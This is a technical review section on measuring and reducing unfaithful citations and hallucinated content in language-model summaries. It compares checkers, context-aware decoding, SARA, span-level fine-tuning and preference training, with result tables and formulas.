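Some systems choose supporting words from the source before writing, then reuse them as citations. This does not clearly make the writing worse. In *LAQuer* (2025), texts produced this way shared more words with the reference texts than plain outputs did, but scored lower on a measure of similarity in meaning.

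*Attributable by Construction* (2026) cites a report that making a model cite sentence by sentence as it writes lowers the quality of its citations. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) instead matches citations to the closest passages after the model has finished, and reports substantial gains over its baseline. But this approach comes too late to prevent an unsupported sentence, and may give that sentence a citation anyway, because the closest passage doesn't necessarily support it.

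Models may choose citations in a similarly shallow way. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced which internal components of Llama 3.1 8B determine whether it adds a citation when answering a factual question. The model relied heavily on simple cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same person or thing. A citation after "Magnesium improves sleep quality" might therefore show only that the cited passage mentions magnesium.

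### How many citations fail to support their sentence

The measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters wrote from scientific papers. Five checkers assessed the same citations and classified between about 3% and about 18% of them as unsupported.

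Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that most of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. That would put the true rate nearer the lower end, but it cannot be calculated from the table. Every checker rejected at least 10% of the supported claims in this test. If they had rejected the models' good citations as often, none of them could have produced a rate as low as 3%, so the labelled claims were evidently harder to judge than the models' citations.

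The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Among the three that give a continuous score, agreement between pairs on unsupported citations was only 0.27 to 0.30. If two of them each flagged 100 citations, about 27 to 30 would be on both lists.

Goo and colleagues built a guard around an imperfect checker to make the checker more useful. When the checker rejects a sentence's citation, the guard looks for another passage that supports the sentence. If it finds none, it flags the sentence for the reader.

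They set the threshold for flagging using citations that people have already labelled as unsupported. Suppose there are 99 of these and the aim is to catch at least 90% of future ones. The software sorts the 99 by the checker's support score, from lowest to highest, and uses the score of number

*k* = (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

as the threshold. It then flags every citation with that score or a lower one. If future unsupported citations resemble the 99, each has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold, however the scores are distributed.

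The rule held on labelled examples that Goo and colleagues had set aside. It may fail if a new model's bad citations are harder to detect. Someone would then have to label new examples and reset the threshold. The rule also doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak checker has to flag many good citations to catch 90% of the bad ones.

### GenAudit and the errors that remain under instruction

Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built *GENAUDIT*, an outside checker that shows a summary beside its source text, highlights unsupported words, suggests replacements and links each sentence to its evidence. They trained the underlying model, Flan-UL2, on Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected.

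They tested it on summaries that eight models wrote of 90 documents: news articles, conversations between doctors and patients, and Reddit posts. The prompt told the models to "only use information that is present in the document". Human annotators still found errors in every model's output. On average, 4.0% of words were wrong, ranging from 1.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 21.8% for Falcon 7B. There were no summaries written without the instruction for comparison, so these figures do not show how much the instruction helped.

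In one case, GPT-4 dated a football association's statement to 10 November 2016. The article did not contain the date, which was actually 17 November. The model had apparently drawn on its training data about the event and got the day wrong.

GenAudit found 40% of the wrong words, and 95% of the words it marked were wrong. The annotators accepted 78% of its replacements. If a user removed every error GenAudit found, the share of wrong words would fall from 4.0% to about 2.4%. The tool found 55% of the wrong words in summaries of news but 23% in summaries of Reddit posts.

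Krishna and colleagues could make GenAudit find about 60% of the wrong words, but then only 40% of the words it marked were wrong. By those figures, it would mark about 6% of all words instead of 1.7%. That may suit someone checking a medical record, who would rather dismiss false alarms than miss an error. GPT-4, which the researchers also tested as a checker, found about as many errors as GenAudit, but only 29% of the words it marked were wrong, and its edits added 9% more words to the summaries.

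In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to insert errors into summaries, such as a changed number or name. Four people, chosen as the best of 23 candidates, had three minutes to check each summary. They found 62% of the wrong words without GenAudit and 79% with it. The result may not hold for ordinary readers or for subtler changes.

### What newer checkers add

Most tools that link a summary to its source give no link for an unsupported sentence, so the reader has to search the whole text to find out what went wrong. *Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) links incorrect sentences to the source too. The table shows how the unfaithful sentences in 45 summaries related to their sources, with examples from the magnesium trial.

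| Relation to the source | Share | Example of an unfaithful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a source sentence | 36% | "Six people taking the placebo reported stomach upset." |
| Belongs at a point where the source lacks it | 36% | "Participants took 200 mg of magnesium." |
| Has no relevant source sentence | 17% | "A drug company funded the trial." |
| Contradicts a source sentence | 11% | "Total sleep time increased." |

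With these links, people needed 30% less time to check summaries of long documents. People had made the links in that experiment, so they were close to ideal. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best of the models that Ernst and colleagues tested at producing links, with an F1 score of 0.61. A score of 1 would mean that it chose exactly the same source sentences as the annotators. It usually found the main sentences but added unnecessary ones. The summaries came from older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the shares in the table may differ for current models.

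A checker can also use signals from inside a model. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) ran small Qwen 2.5 models on summaries and recorded how each word's probability changed through the model's layers and how much attention the model paid to the source compared with the summary so far. A simple classifier then used these signals to predict whether the summary contained a hallucination.

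| Checker | Warnings that were correct | Faulty summaries found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBrief, 3 billion parameters | 32% | 77% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 31% | 97% | 0.47 |
| RAG-HAT, a trained Llama 3 8B | 77% | 59% | 0.67 |

TrueBrief's checker nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score at much lower cost, but two thirds of the warnings from each were false. RAG-HAT gave far fewer false warnings but missed four in ten faulty summaries.

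Lakara and colleagues report that their smallest model is highly proficient at detecting hallucinations in its own summaries, with an F1 score of 0.81. However, 76 of the 100 summaries in that test were faulty, so a checker that flagged every summary would have scored 0.86. The model's warnings were correct 93% of the time, compared with 76% for flagging everything, but it missed 28% of the faulty summaries.

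### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Another approach reduces the influence of parametric knowledge while the model is writing. At each step, the software runs the model twice, once with the source text in the prompt and once without it. It then favours words that the source text made more probable. This is called context-aware decoding. Each word's new score is

*score* = (1 + *α*) × *logit with source* − *α* × *logit without source*

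A logit is the model's raw score for a word, before the software converts the scores into probabilities. The weight *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and the method has no effect when *α* is zero. If a word has probability *p* with the source text and *q* without it, its new probability is proportional to *p*^(1 + *α*) ÷ *q*^*α*.

Suppose the model has written "The supplement" and the only possible next words are "may" and "will". With *α* = 0.5, the calculation could look like this:

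| | "may" | "will" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the source text (*p*) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Probability without it (*q*) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| *p*^1.5 ÷ *q*^0.5 | 0.675 | 0.456 |
| New probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The model would have chosen "will". After the adjustment it chooses "may", because the source text more than doubled that word's probability.

The same calculation can also remove a hedge. Suppose the model was trained on so many cautious articles about supplements that "may" has a probability of 0.80 without the source text and 0.55 with it. The calculation lowers the probability of "may" to 0.40, and the model writes "will" instead. This happens because the method favours words that the source text makes more likely, even when they don't match its meaning.

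*SARA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with a third run, in which the prompt contains only the key sentences of the source. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets new weights for the three runs at each word. The table shows results on news articles, scored by FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | SARA |
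|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 3B | 70.5 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| OPT 7B | 85.6 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.3 | 93.1 | 94.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the simpler method, and the models that started with higher scores gained much less. All four models are small and were old by 2025. The prompt asked only for a summary, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method still helps when the user also tells the model to use only the source.

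SARA's small network learned partly from FactKB scores, which could inflate its result on the same measure. When Liu and colleagues removed FactKB from the training, GPT-Neo still scored 84.6, so training on FactKB explains only part of the gain. GPT-4 also ranked the summaries GPT-Neo wrote with SARA as the most faithful of the three in 53% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The summaries also generally matched the reference summaries better, so there was no obvious loss of content. But too strong an adjustment makes the results worse. With context-aware decoding, GPT-Neo's FactKB score rose from 70.5 to 83.6 at *α* = 0.5 and fell back to 73.9 at *α* = 1. Both methods also require access to the model's probabilities for every possible word, which users of a chat website don't have.

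### Training against unfaithful words

Changing a model's weights avoids extra work each time it writes a summary. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 111,897 summaries of news and conversations, written by four small models. GPT-4o marked the words that were inconsistent with the source. It found such words in 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of conversations and 83% of Llama 3.2 1B's.

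The baseline was a model trained only on the summaries without marked words. Huang and colleagues compared it with three techniques that also use the faulty summaries:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses normal training for the marked words. For a marked word with probability *p*, it minimises *ε* log *p*, where *ε* is the weight given to faulty examples.
- **Unlikelihood training** minimises −*ε* log(1 − *p*), which also makes the marked word less probable.
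- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's.

The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of faithfulness for summaries of conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
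|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood training helped all four models, and task vector negation helped the two larger ones slightly more. Gradient ascent helped little, and only when *ε* was about 0.01. At higher values, it could leave a model unable to write coherent text, whereas unlikelihood training still helped when *ε* was 0.7.

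Judging by the formulas, one reason may be that log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, so gradient ascent keeps changing the model even after the marked word has become very improbable. In unlikelihood training, the loss, −log(1 − *p*), approaches zero as *p* does, so lowering *p* further barely reduces it.

GPT-4o both marked the training errors and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4o rates poorly. AlignScore also improved, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. A third measure, BARTScore, mostly got worse, but Huang and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because it depends on word probabilities, which the training deliberately changes.

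All three measures concern faithfulness, so they could miss a loss of content. In one conversation, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday, and asks Robert to collect some balloons. The baseline summary wrongly says that Robert will provide the shop's address. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly says that he asked for the address, but leaves out why Pam needs help.

### Preference training for small models

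Lakara and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Huang and colleagues did not, using pairs of summaries they made themselves. The preferred answer in each pair was a good summary. They made the rejected one from it by replacing names and other details with false ones, then paraphrasing some sentences to add unsupported information. They kept the style similar so that the model would learn to avoid the errors rather than a way of writing.

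They compared DPO with the original Qwen 2.5 models and with supervised fine-tuning on the good summaries alone. GPT-4o estimated the share of statements in each summary that the source supported. It also rated from 1 to 5 how completely each summary covered a reference summary.

| Model size | Supported statements: original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Completeness: original | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
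| 0.5B | 72% | 73% | 77% | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 81% | 84% | 86% | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3B | 91% | 93% | 93% | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 7B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

DPO did not clearly reduce completeness, and fluency ratings stayed within about 0.1 of the original models'. Its advantage over fine-tuning was 4 points for the smallest model and had disappeared at 3 billion parameters. The larger models had less room to improve, so this does not show that preference training stops working as models grow. It suggests that training on these artificial errors does little for a model when over 90% of its statements are already supported.

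The choice of errors affected the results. For the smallest model, changing only names and details gave a score of 71%, slightly below the 73% from fine-tuning. Adding a small amount of unsupported information raised the score to 77%, but adding a lot lowered it to 71% again. Using several rejected summaries for each good one did not help either. Badly corrupted summaries may be too easy to tell from good ones for the model to learn much about subtle mistakes.

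### Effects on strengthening, softening and emphasis

The detectors and judges in these experiments score all kinds of unfaithful statements together, so a rise from 72% to 77% in supported statements does not show whether the summaries contained fewer strengthened claims. The errors in TrueBrief's training pairs were false details and additions, so the training did not specifically teach the model to keep hedges such as "may".

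Researchers could adapt the method by making the rejected summary identical to the good one except for a missing hedge or a change from past to present tense. They would also need to include some pairs in which the rejected summary is too cautious, or the model might learn to add "may" everywhere. They would then need to measure certainty directly, as Belem and colleagues did.

The evidence is more direct for claims that conflict with a model's training. For these claims, Zahraei and colleagues roughly halved the gap in faithfulness by rebuilding the preference pairs.

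Outside checkers can miss softened claims for the same reason entailment classifiers do. GenAudit's training examples removed or replaced unsupported facts, so they would not clearly train it to mark a softened claim such as "may have fallen asleep sooner".

The completeness rating in TrueBrief is the closest evidence on emphasis. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate good summaries raised its rating from 3.30 to 3.79, which suggests that training can change which points a summary includes. The rating does not cover the order of the points or how much space each one gets.
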